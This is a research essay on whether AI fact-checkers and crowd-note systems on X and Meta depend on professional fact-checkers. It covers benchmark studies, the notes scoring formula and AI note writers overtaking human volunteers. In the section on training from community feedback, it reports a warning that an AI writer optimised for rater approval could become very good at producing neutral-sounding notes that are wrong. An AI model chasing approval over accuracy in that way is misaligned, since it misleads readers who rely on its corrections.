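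The six-level scale also explains part of the poor performance without sources, since calling a "mostly false" claim "false" is scored as entirely wrong. Models score better when they only have to separate true from false. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, a much older model, was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims in a true-or-false test. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a study of crowd notes, includes a similar test of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The model scored a macro F1 of 0.725, compared with about 0.48 for calling every claim false, but it recognised only 66% of the true and mostly true claims.

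The 0.90 score is therefore almost worthless as evidence about AI's ability to check facts. It is more useful as evidence that AI depends on fact-checkers, because a system that looks up answers needs somebody to write them. But DeVerna and colleagues didn't measure how large that dependence is. They tested models with PolitiFact's answers, with no sources, and with a web search that included PolitiFact, but not with a web search that excluded fact-checkers. GPT-4o scored 0.76 with ordinary search. A score of 0.70 with every fact-checking site blocked would have meant that the fact-checks helped only a little, while a score of 0.30 would have meant that its performance depended almost entirely on them.

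### Evidence without the verdict

The field has had this lookup problem for years. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, cite a 2022 finding that the "evidence" in some popular test sets often came from the same fact-check that gave the ruling. Test designers now try harder to keep the answer out. For *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), researchers removed more than 150 fact-checking domains from the search results and restricted the search to pages published before the claim.

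Another approach is to give a model the fact-check with the verdict removed. If the model can still reach the right conclusion, it must be using something in the article other than the verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) did this with 190 claims in each of four languages. In each article, an AI model deleted every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict. Two small language models then judged the claims from the remaining text.

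One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was right about 80% of the English claims. When Shah damaged the articles further by deleting some of the sentences most closely related to the claim, the score fell to 56%. Changing details in those sentences instead reduced it to 22%, and changing more of them reduced it to 17%. The model was evidently following the article's contents, since it followed them even when they were wrong.

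It is hard to tell from the 80% how much the intact articles helped. Nearly all the English claims were false, so a model that tended to answer "false" would do well, and an article can read like a debunking even without its conclusion. Shah also didn't report how the models did with no article at all. But these problems don't explain why altering a few details hurt the models' performance so much.

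The articles were also far less useful in languages other than English. Llama was right on only 18% of the Romanian claims, but on 51% after Shah had them translated into English. A larger model would probably do better, like the chatbot that found the Turkish debunk for Caulfield.

Shah's results suggest that models benefit from the reporting inside a fact-check, such as a council's answer about who is renting its offices, as well as from the verdict. If so, a bare list of claims and verdicts would not serve them as well as full articles do.

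### Knowledge from training

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, found signs that models sometimes rely less on the evidence they are given than they appear to. They gave a model a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and asked for a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that supported it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds of deletions in total. A model that relied only on the sentences should have switched to "not enough information" once the support was gone.

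The models often kept their original verdicts. On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o mini retained about 45% of its initial accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. Llama 3.1 8B retained 56% and 32%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite behaved much more as it should, retaining 25% and less than 2%. The models that the team had trained further in the usual way, on claims paired with their evidence, changed their verdicts least. They kept about 89% of their accuracy throughout, even though they no longer had any evidence to base their verdicts on.

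Some of this persistence arises because an article may contain a second sentence that supports the same claim, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the test set's lists of evidence miss some of these. But knowledge from training also seems to contribute. On three of the team's four sets of claims, an ordinary Llama model's internal state moved closer to its state when answering from memory alone as the evidence was removed.

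A model that answers correctly without access to a fact-check may still have learned the answer from it in training, so such results don't show that models can manage without fact-checkers. Suppose PolitiFact debunks a rumour in 2022 and a developer trains a model on the article in 2024. If a researcher hid the article in 2026 and the model still answered correctly about the rumour, it would look independent of PolitiFact, even though it may have learned the answer from that article.

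Deng and colleagues did not set out to test how much AI answers depend on published fact-checking, and their claims came from Wikipedia and scientific sources, not fact-checks. A clean test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with fact-checks in its training data and one without. That would be very expensive with a large model, and researchers would also have to find and remove every news story and forum post that repeated a fact-checker's findings.

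Lu and Setiawan found an easier way to detect when a model relies on memory, though it doesn't show where the memory came from. They asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized Chinese model, about claims from an existing test set without giving it evidence, then asked again with the names of people, places and organisations replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims that Qwen recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. The change had no such effect on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before almost all of the claims were made. Qwen's overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and it defaulted to answering "false".

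Some of what Qwen had remembered probably came from sources other than fact-checkers. Lu and Setiawan's examples include Kanye West's run for president in 2020 and Russia's announcement of a COVID-19 vaccine, which newspapers widely reported. Answers about false claims may depend more on fact-checks, because a fact-check may be the only page that contradicts an obscure rumour.

Models also do worse on claims that appeared after their training ended. In *RealFactBench*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on claims from after 2025. This is consistent with models learning from fact-checks but doesn't prove it, because a model whose training ended in 2024 has missed everything else written in 2025 as well as the fact-checks.

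### Newer models without the fact-check

The models in DeVerna and colleagues' study date from early 2025 or before and are now several generations old. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under conditions closer to having no relevant fact-check available. Their test draws on the work of 104 fact-checking organisations, and they add new claims every quarter. The latest set had 1,000 claims from the first three months of 2026, too recent for any of the models to have learned about them in training. Web searches returned only pages older than the claim, which should have excluded any fact-check of it.

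The models had to decide whether each claim was acceptable as presented, was not, or couldn't be settled either way. These are the shares they got right:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 60% |

The best systems were therefore right about nine times in ten when the fact-check was in neither their training data nor their search results. Taken at face value, this means the fact-check could add at most about ten percentage points of accuracy on claims like these. GPT-4o, the one model in the table that DeVerna and colleagues also tested, did far worse than the newer systems. AI systems may have become much less dependent on finding the exact article in little more than a year.

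The test may make the models look more independent than they are. AI models had written about half of the claims by using fact-checks to correct false ones. Rothermel and colleagues found no consistent sign that these were easier to judge. But they had also used the fact-checks to reword the original claims so that each was clear and complete. The models being tested therefore didn't have to work out exactly what someone was claiming, which is one of a fact-checker's first jobs.

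The search restriction may also have been incomplete. Lu and Setiawan cite a 2026 finding that search engines' date filters still let through some later pages. Even a perfect filter would not have removed older fact-checks of the same rumour, which matters because false claims often come back.

In another way, the test was harsher than real life, because the filter also hid news reports and official denials from the days after a claim appeared, which an ordinary chatbot could have read. Lu and Setiawan's work gives some idea of how much such pages help. With fact-checking sites removed from the evidence, adding pages dated after the claim raised Qwen's accuracy from 78% to 84%, although part of that gain arose because many claims had no earlier page that the researchers could date.

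The individual scores are also uncertain, because each comes from a single run. On a broader sample of claims from 2020 to early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got fewer right with search (73%) than without it (76%), while Gemini 3 Flash still improved with search, from 90% to 94%.

Consumer chatbots can do much worse on fresh rumours. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). Ten claims is a small sample, and NewsGuard picked them because they were false and spreading, but corrections are most useful for claims like these.

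Full Fact's before-and-after trial comes closest to the ideal experiment. In the first five months, it found 39 major errors in chatbots' answers. In one case, most of the models tested wrongly identified an AI-generated picture as a real photo of a cabin window from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger had nearly been sucked out. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others continued to give wrong answers.

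These 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and other outlets may have published corrections in the same few days. Full Fact also has an obvious interest in showing that chatbots need it. Still, unlike a test on archived claims, the trial covers the period when a false claim is spreading and nobody has yet published the answer.

AI answers probably depend most on published fact-checks when hardly any other sources contradict a claim. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, took about 12,000 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs and worked out the answers from web pages, without relying on fact-checkers' verdicts. A simulated user who accepted the first clear answer from a search engine was right on more than 88% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but on only 32% to 45% of those whose answer was "no". The language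 models were also less accurate on the "no" questions, but the gap was smaller.

Liu and colleagues connect the models' gap to a known tendency to agree with the user. That can't be the whole explanation, because the search results had the same problem without having that tendency. The reason may simply be that people write web pages about things that happened and seldom about things that didn't. Fact-checkers are among the few who routinely write about things that didn't happen.

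## How much do crowd notes depend on fact-checkers?

Volunteers who write crowd notes also struggle to find sources about events that never happened. Raters favour notes with good sources, and for an obscure rumour the only good source may be a fact-check. Some notes would become harder to write if fact-checkers published less. How many depends on how often notes need the fact-checks they cite, and how often notes that don't cite a fact-check still rely on one.

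### How a note gets approved

Newcomers to Community Notes on X can only rate other people's notes. They can write their own once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, *Community Notes*, 2025). A writer drafts a note on a post, usually with a link, and other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until enough of them agree, the note is marked "needs more ratings" and the public can't see it. In most cases X locks the status after two weeks.

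If X counted votes, the larger or better organised side could decide which notes appeared. Instead, its software estimates how much of a note's support comes from people who would be expected to like it anyway, and discounts that part. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula. It treats "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1, and predicts each rating as:

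μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and i_u is how much more or less generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note's appeal to people whatever their viewpoint is i_n. The software searches for the values that best fit all the ratings. To be labelled helpful, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40, a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, and to meet several smaller conditions.

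Suppose group A has a viewpoint of +1, group B has a viewpoint of −1, and everyone would give an average note 0.2. Thirty people from A rate a note helpful (1) and ten from B rate it not helpful (0). The values that fit are an appeal of 0.3 and a slant of 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for group A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for group B. The note fails despite 75% support. A hundred more supporters from A wouldn't change those values, since the formula already predicts that people in A will like it.

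Now suppose twenty people from each group rate a second note, and fourteen in each group call it helpful. It has only 70% support, but the average rating is 0.7 in both groups, so its slant is 0 and its appeal is 0.5, which is enough.

The real system also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, roughly as if each note started with nine ratings of zero. The second note has 40 ratings, so its score falls to 0.5 × 40 ÷ 49, or 0.41, and it just passes. With the same mix of opinions but only 20 ratings, it would score 0.34 and stay hidden. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes on X that met every other condition of the main formula, and a third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they had. X shows about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

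The software infers viewpoints only from how people have rated earlier notes, so the main divide it finds could be about something other than politics. A technical expert gave the example of a divide over a football star in evidence for the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion on Meta's version of the system. The formula also doesn't measure accuracy, so it will reject a true note that one side dislikes and can pass a false one that both sides like.

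### How often notes cite a fact-check

Borenstein and colleagues studied whether notes can replace professional fact-checkers, and found that at least 5% of 664,000 notes on X linked to a fact-checking source. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among notes rated not helpful. The sample came from the 1.5 million notes that volunteers had written by 6 January 2025. The researchers excluded notes in languages other than English, notes arguing that a post was not misleading, and notes that mentioned ads, spam or phishing.

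An earlier study had found far fewer. Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma (2024), in *Who Checks the Checkers?*, reported that fact-checking sources received just 1.2% of the links in notes, while news sites received 55%. Stewart and colleagues later arrived at a figure between the two. The three studies counted different things:

| Study | Notes on X | What counted as a fact-check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
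| Kangur and colleagues | 544,995, from January 2021 to January 2024 | fact-checking sites, with newspapers' own fact-checks probably counted as news | 1.2% of links |
| Borenstein and colleagues | 664,000 in English, from January 2021 to January 2025 | a list of fact-checking sites, plus any address containing a version of "fact-check" | at least 5% of notes |
| Stewart and colleagues | 671,358 in 79 languages, from September 2024 to June 2025 | 185 organisations accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network | 3.2% of notes |

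Borenstein and colleagues suggest that the 1.2% figure is low because Kangur and colleagues used a shorter list of fact-checkers and classed the fact-checking desks of large news outlets as news. One of their examples is a note on a post that claimed Thailand was about to cancel its contract for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The note quoted a denial from an official at the country's National Vaccine Institute and linked to a fact-check by the Associated Press. A study that sorts links by website would count that link as news.

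The share of links will also be lower than the share of notes whenever writers cite several sources. A note that links to one fact-check and two newspapers counts fully towards the share of notes, but only one of its three links counts towards the share of links. Borenstein and colleagues also removed notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which probably raised their figure because the writers of such notes seldom have a fact-check to cite. Stewart and colleagues probably found less than 5% because they counted only links to accredited organisations, whereas Borenstein and colleagues also accepted any address that contained a version of "fact-check". Language doesn't explain Stewart and colleagues' low figure, because it was also 3.2% for English notes alone.

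Fact-checks appear more often in notes on health, science and scams than in notes on technology or sport. Borenstein and colleagues also expected fact-checks to matter more when a post belonged to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Michelle Obama is a man. They had GPT-4 classify about 8,000 notes, half of which linked to a fact-check, along with the posts they answered. Of the notes that linked to a fact-check, 44% concerned a broader narrative, compared with 22% of the rest.

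From this they conclude that notes on such narratives are twice as likely to cite fact-checks as other sources. This holds in the sample only because it was built so that half its notes cited a fact-check. If 7% of all helpful notes cite one, the same percentages imply that about 13% of helpful notes on broader narratives do, compared with 5% of other helpful notes. Fact-checks matter more for conspiracy theories, but most helpful notes on these theories still rely on other sources.

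### What notes would lose without fact-checks

Stewart and colleagues call the reliance on fact-checkers "minimal", whereas Borenstein and colleagues say that volunteers can't produce high-quality notes without them. Counting links gives a rough estimate of the direct loss, though it can't settle the disagreement. In Stewart and colleagues' data, 12.7% of notes that cited an accredited fact-checker were rated helpful, compared with 8.1% of the rest. About 2,700 of the roughly 55,000 helpful notes cited one. If all of those had disappeared, X would have shown about 5% fewer notes. If their writers had found other sources and their notes had been rated helpful at the same 8.1% rate as the rest, X would have shown about 2% fewer.

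Fact-checkers draw a much stronger conclusion from similar figures. *Faster, trusted, and more useful* (2025), by the Spanish organisation Maldita.es, analysed nearly 1.2 million notes from 2024. According to a summary by the Trusted Information Alliance (2025), 12% of the notes that cited fact-checkers became visible, compared with 8.3% overall, and they appeared 90 minutes sooner. The report's lead author told Poynter (2025) that crowdsourced checking "cannot really be effective without professional fact-checking organizations". Maldita.es has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a gap of about four percentage points is weak evidence for it.

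The gap may not be due to the fact-checks. Professional fact-checkers prefer claims they can settle with firm evidence, and raters may agree more easily on notes about those claims, whatever sources the notes cite. Some of the advantage may also come from having a link at all. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of disagreement among raters, cites earlier work in which an external link multiplied the odds of a helpful judgement by 2.33. In a sample of 20,000 heavily rated notes, Borenstein and colleagues found that those citing fact-checks received more praise for good sources but also more complaints about missing or unreliable ones.

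However, counting links misses an unknown amount of indirect dependence. A volunteer might read Full Fact's article on Katie Hopkins, follow its link to Hansard and cite only Hansard. Another might cite a newspaper that had repeated a fact-checker's findings. Neither note would count as relying on fact-checkers in any of the three studies, even though the volunteers might not have found the answer without them.

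Many notes don't need this help. When a user posted an election map as proof that fraud had turned California from red to blue, the note pointed out that the map showed Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984 and linked to Wikipedia. Anyone who recognised the map could have written it. For the Thai vaccine note, somebody had to get an answer from an official before a volunteer could quote it. Around 95% of notes cite no fact-checker. Most of these are probably more like the Reagan note, but we can't tell from their links how many relied on reporting, as the Thai note did.

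The share of notes that cite fact-checkers also varies widely by language. Only 1.4% of Arabic notes cited an accredited fact-checker, compared with 11.2% of Italian notes. Of the Italian notes that did, fewer than a quarter cited an organisation that publishes mainly in Italian, so volunteers can use fact-checkers that publish mainly in other languages, though this may be harder for local claims. In Stewart and colleagues' list, 24 languages had just one accredited organisation. One was Norwegian, in which 6.7% of notes cited a fact-checker and three-quarters of those linked to the Norwegian one. If that organisation closed, comparing Norwegian notes before and after would give better evidence of dependence than counting links.

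### Speed, and falsehoods that come back

Crowds can judge claims well. *Two Fault Lines* cites evidence that a small, politically balanced group can match professional fact-checkers on contested political news. In one study, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, according to Laprevotte. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also describes small, diverse groups as about as precise as professionals, but adds that the notes often rely on professionals' work.

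The evidence on whether crowds are faster than experts is mixed. Augenstein and colleagues cite one study in which 20 to 30 people with different politics reached accurate verdicts faster than experts, and another in which the crowd was faster in less than 6% of cases. A group assembled by researchers can reach a verdict quickly, but on X somebody first has to notice the post and write a note, and then enough people from both sides have to rate it.

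Comparing average delays can make notes look faster than they are. Laprevotte reports that during the 2022 US midterm elections, half of all institutional fact-checks appeared four or more days after a false narrative first emerged, whereas the 26-hour delay for notes is counted from the post. If someone repeats a two-year-old rumour on Monday and a note appears on Tuesday, the note's delay is one day, even though a fact-checker may have dealt with the rumour two years earlier.

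Augenstein and colleagues say that note writers often choose claims that professionals have already checked. They also describe research on Wikipedia-style collaboration in which laypeople often beat experts only because they could consult existing fact-checks. So for familiar falsehoods, part of the crowd's speed comes from work that others have already done and paid for. Old fact-checks would keep helping for years after their publishers closed, if the pages stayed online.

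Volunteers are more independent when no fact-check exists yet. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) write that human note writers are good at covering breaking news and niche subjects they know well. Three of the team work on Community Notes at X, so they aren't neutral, but the point is plausible. For example, an aviation enthusiast who recognises an old crash video can write a note without waiting for a fact-check.

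### How Meta's notes have performed

Meta built its crowd-note system from X's published algorithm. *Community Notes*, Meta's guide to the system, limits each note to 500 characters and requires it to include a link. A contributor's ratings begin to count after the first ten. Because of the link requirement, Meta's volunteers need some published source even for a correction they could make from their own knowledge.

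In September 2025, Meta said that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 Community Notes and that 6% had been published, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. That is about 900 published notes in roughly five months. A year later, Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July 2026. By the autumn, it was publishing an average of 240 notes a day.

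For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 helpful notes from the month before the US midterm elections of November 2026. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected false posts by politicians, which Meta's paid fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. But many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts, so a count of notes overstates how many false claims the volunteers have corrected.

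In the European Union, where Meta still pays fact-checkers, the company put fact-check labels on 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). That is far more than the 50,000 notes in the United States, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the European one counts every labelled post, and Meta's software can label thousands of copies once a fact-checker has rated a post. Mündges says that every copy of a post needs its own note. Meta's guide, however, describes a way to attach a note to near-identical posts in the same app, but only if enough contributors agree.

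The European figure, which works out at about 135,000 labels a day, also casts doubt on Meta's claim to Indicator that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as under the old programme. Unless the old American programme was tiny by comparison, 240 notes a day could double its daily total only if Meta left out the copies or attached each note to hundreds of posts. Notes also don't reduce a post's reach, as the old labels did.

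A platform that replaces fact-checkers with notes therefore risks losing coverage well before its volunteers run out of sources. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes, and in 74% of cases X never showed them. More fact-checks would have helped some of those notes, but a better source can't do much for a note that one side refuses to rate as helpful. This may partly explain why so few of the Instagram posts that AFP had checked carried a note.

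The loss of sources would come more slowly. American volunteers can still cite fact-checkers that survive on other income, so Meta continues to benefit from work it no longer pays for. The Oversight Board expects that cutting support for fact-checkers will leave note writers with fewer reliable sources, especially in countries with little other reliable media. Meta's planned switch to notes in 16 Latin American countries would test that prediction.

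Based on Stewart and colleagues' figures, about 4% of helpful Spanish-language notes on X cite an accredited fact-checker. Volunteers who write in Spanish could probably keep correcting posts that misuse old photographs or misread maps without fact-checkers. But to check a claim about a government contract, they would need a newspaper willing to ask the ministry.

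## Are AI note writers displacing human volunteers?

Since September 2025, X has let automated accounts propose crowd notes alongside human volunteers. A year later, six accounts run by X itself were writing more than half of the notes that the public saw. X's engineers see these accounts as adding to the volunteers' work, while some outside observers see them as replacing it. The available figures suggest that X now shows many more notes than before, but somewhat fewer written by people. It is much less clear that AI writers caused this decline.

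### How an AI account gets to write notes

X announced AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first one on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rules. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can build an AI writer, using an X account that doesn't already contribute to Community Notes. AI writers can propose notes but can't rate them.

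X gives these accounts lists of posts that users have questioned, either by pressing a button to request a note or by asking Grok under the post whether it is true. The shortest list, which is the only one new accounts see, has about 430 posts a day, and the longest has about 24,000.

An AI account first has to submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, and at least 98% must get past a filter for harassment and abuse. A small model trained on past ratings also predicts how well raters would receive them. After that, the number of notes an account may propose each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

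(helpful notes − not helpful notes) ÷ all notes

An account with 14 helpful notes, 4 not helpful and 82 undecided has a hit rate of (14 − 4) ÷ 100, or 10%, and may propose 50 notes a day. An account with a hit rate of 20% may propose 500, so a few successful accounts can easily dominate. Of the 65 accounts that had started the trial, 32 went on to publish notes for rating and 19 were still active.

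### How X's own writer works

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which X's engineers built and run through several accounts. A model first predicts which of the listed posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, from signals such as how quickly a post is spreading and how often its author's earlier posts received notes. The model discards 83% of posts on the longest list.

Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts. Both can search the web and X, open links, and examine images and video. The standard Grok 4.20 is given detailed instructions, while CN Grok, which had extra training on Community Notes data, needs only brief ones. Each writes up to three drafts, or declines if the post isn't misleading or the sources aren't good enough. The system keeps the best draft from each.

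Several more models then try to remove drafts that raters would dislike. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, another compares the note with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and a third examines screenshots of the post and the linked pages. For instance, if a note says a photo is old, the source has to show exactly the same photo.

Once raters can see a note, the software checks its ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail. It may also propose a revised note one hour and three hours later. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 of them. Raters approved about 3,600, or 1.5% of the drafts.

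### What the software learns from people

Raters' decisions shape nearly every stage of this process. The model that selects posts learned from cases where raters did or didn't approve a note. CN Grok learned from notes people had found helpful, and the deletion software learned from the early ratings of past notes.

Li and colleagues had proposed this kind of training in 2025, under the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback". In their version, a model first learns to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. Software combines the predictions to estimate the note's appeal across viewpoints, which X's approval algorithm also calculates. The AI writer then trains to raise that estimate.

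A writer trained in this way learns to produce notes that raters approve of, which aren't always true. Li and colleagues warn that it could become very good at producing neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. Raters catch some errors. In October 2025, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that misdated a new MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston to 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread and became the basis for a since-deleted post by Senator Ted Cruz.

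Because AI accounts can't rate notes, the training signal could survive a fall in the number of human writers if enough people kept rating. Raters far outnumber writers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* puts the number of people who write or rate in a given month at about 605,000, of whom only about 40,000 write. But AI would have written more and more of the notes that people rate. X's model for selecting posts already counts an approved note as a success whether a person or AI wrote it, so fewer and fewer of its examples show what people chose to correct without AI's help.

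### From one note in ten to more than half

AI writers took about eight months to overtake people. In November 2025, Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported that Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes since the start of September, of which 174 were helpful. The best human contributor had 105 helpful notes from 443 attempts. Even so, Mantzarlis thought that AI accounts weren't replacing humans yet. By February, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, expected AI to reach half of all helpful notes by December 2026. Indicator found that it had got there by May. Another *Briefing*, by DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, has the latest figure:

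| Period | Whose notes | Share of helpful notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | eight AI accounts | 5% to 10% a day | CJR |
| December 2025 | AI writers | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | AI writers | about 18% | Indicator |
| Early February 2026 | AI writers | about 23% | Silverman and Mantzarlis |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | the Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
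| September 2026 | the Community Writer's six accounts | 55% | DiResta |

The last two rows leave out other AI writers, so the full AI share was higher.

In June the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes but received only 22% of all ratings, partly because weak notes are deleted before many people have rated them. DiResta calculates that about 9% of all the notes it proposes, including those later deleted, are rated helpful. Other leading AI writers do no worse, and some of the most prolific human writers do better.

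### How many human notes have gone

X doesn't say how many helpful notes by people it now shows compared with a year ago, but its other figures allow an estimate. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between the four weeks ending on 1 September 2025 and the four weeks ending on 20 September 2026. The first AI writer joined the day after the earlier period ended, so people wrote all of that period's notes. For every 100 of those notes, there were 186 in the later period, counting notes by both people and AI.

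If the Community Writer's share in September was still 52%, as in June, people wrote at most 48% of the 186 notes, or about 89, a fall of at least 11%. DiResta puts the September share at 55%, which leaves at most 45%, or about 84 notes, a fall of at least 16%.

The fall is probably larger, because the remaining 45% includes notes by other AI writers. DiResta reports that the Community Writer's accounts wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September. If the other AI writers had a similar success rate, they could account for up to about six percentage points of the helpful notes. People could then have written as little as about 39%, or roughly 72 notes. On these figures, helpful notes by people fell by between 16% and 28%.

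People wrote 16 to 28 fewer notes on X, while AI writers supplied between 102 and 114, or at least four for every human note lost. That is an improvement if the only goal is for more posts to carry a correction.

The estimate has two weaknesses. It compares one month with another, and the news may have given volunteers more to correct in August 2025. The notes counted as human also include some by bots that don't use X's official channel for AI writers. CJR found one such account, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, mostly warnings about deceptive websites. If an account like that slowed down, the human total could fall without any volunteers leaving.

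Human and AI notes have also become harder to tell apart. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes "collaborative notes", which X began testing in early 2026. A volunteer requests an AI draft, which people then refine. Some volunteers who seem to have stopped writing may have switched to collaborative notes.

### Would volunteers have written the notes anyway?

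Miller and colleagues call AI and human writers "broadly complementary". Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had notes proposed only by AI, 30% only by people, and 28% by both. If people would have missed the AI-only posts, AI increased the number of posts that got a helpful note.

However, Miller and colleagues' explanation for the AI-only group fits displacement at least as well. They suggest that human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write an alternative. Some of those people would presumably have written a note if the AI hadn't written one first. On posts where both the Community Writer and somebody else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

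A volunteer who finds a good note already in place could also move on to another post. In that case, AI would change what people write about without reducing how much they write. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute of about 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, offers some support for this. AI output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February, while people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 a month. The institute concludes that AI was adding to human work and not displacing it.

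That range does not rule out a fall of a tenth or more. The study also ended before AI writers became dominant. They wrote only 7.4% of the notes in the period and 13.9% of the helpful ones.

In X's June figures, the Community Writer's roughly 40,000 submissions were 41% of all proposed notes, so everyone else must have written roughly 58,000 in four weeks. Even without the few thousand that probably came from other AI writers, this is close to the volume R Street Institute found. But only about 6% of those 58,000 notes had been rated helpful by the end of the month, compared with 8.9% of human notes in R Street Institute's data. Some notes from late June were still waiting for ratings, which would explain part of the gap. Apart from that delay, people seem to have been writing about as many notes as before, while X showed fewer of them.

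AI writers could displace human volunteers in two ways. First, raters may see little reason to approve a second note on a post that already has a good one. Second, AI notes take up raters' time. They received about 5% of ratings in the period R Street Institute studied, and the Community Writer alone received 22% in June. Laprevotte found that a third of otherwise eligible notes would have passed with more ratings, so losing ratings to AI notes could matter a great deal, unless those ratings would never have gone to human notes anyway.

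The success rate was already falling before AI writers arrived, so they can't have caused that earlier decline. Indicator reported in October 2025 that the share of notes rated helpful had dropped from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

### What happens when people and software compete

Li and Bakker, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared an AI note writer with human volunteers on the same posts (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). They built the AI writer themselves and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on some of the same posts. More than 42,000 people gave about 108,000 ratings.

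Raters approved 18% of the volunteers' notes and 13% of the AI notes, but this gap may partly reflect the volunteers' head start. Volunteers could write a note at once, whereas X showed AI writers a post only after enough users had questioned it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes also had more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for AI notes, and X's algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

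Li and Bakker compared individual ratings of AI and human notes on the 0-to-1 scale that X's algorithm uses. They sorted raters into left, centre and right by their past ratings. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among raters in the centre, nearly as much higher among those on the left, and only about 0.01 higher among those on the right. Raters were more likely to say that the AI notes used neutral language and cited good sources.

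Another comparison used only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, and reran X's algorithm on them. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. Slightly more of the AI notes passed, 2.4% against 1.9%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

So a volunteer who wrote at the same time as this software would have done slightly worse with raters, and the software's main disadvantage was that it started late. The Community Writer has largely overcome this by working from the longest list, which lets it reach some posts within ten minutes. Li and Bakker compared raters' approval, not accuracy.

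R Street Institute found that AI note writers have trouble judging which posts need a note, which may leave room for human volunteers. When raters marked an AI note as not helpful, they said in 51% of cases that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42% for human notes. For example, one AI note identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was obviously a joke. Li and Bakker's AI writer also had no clear advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content.

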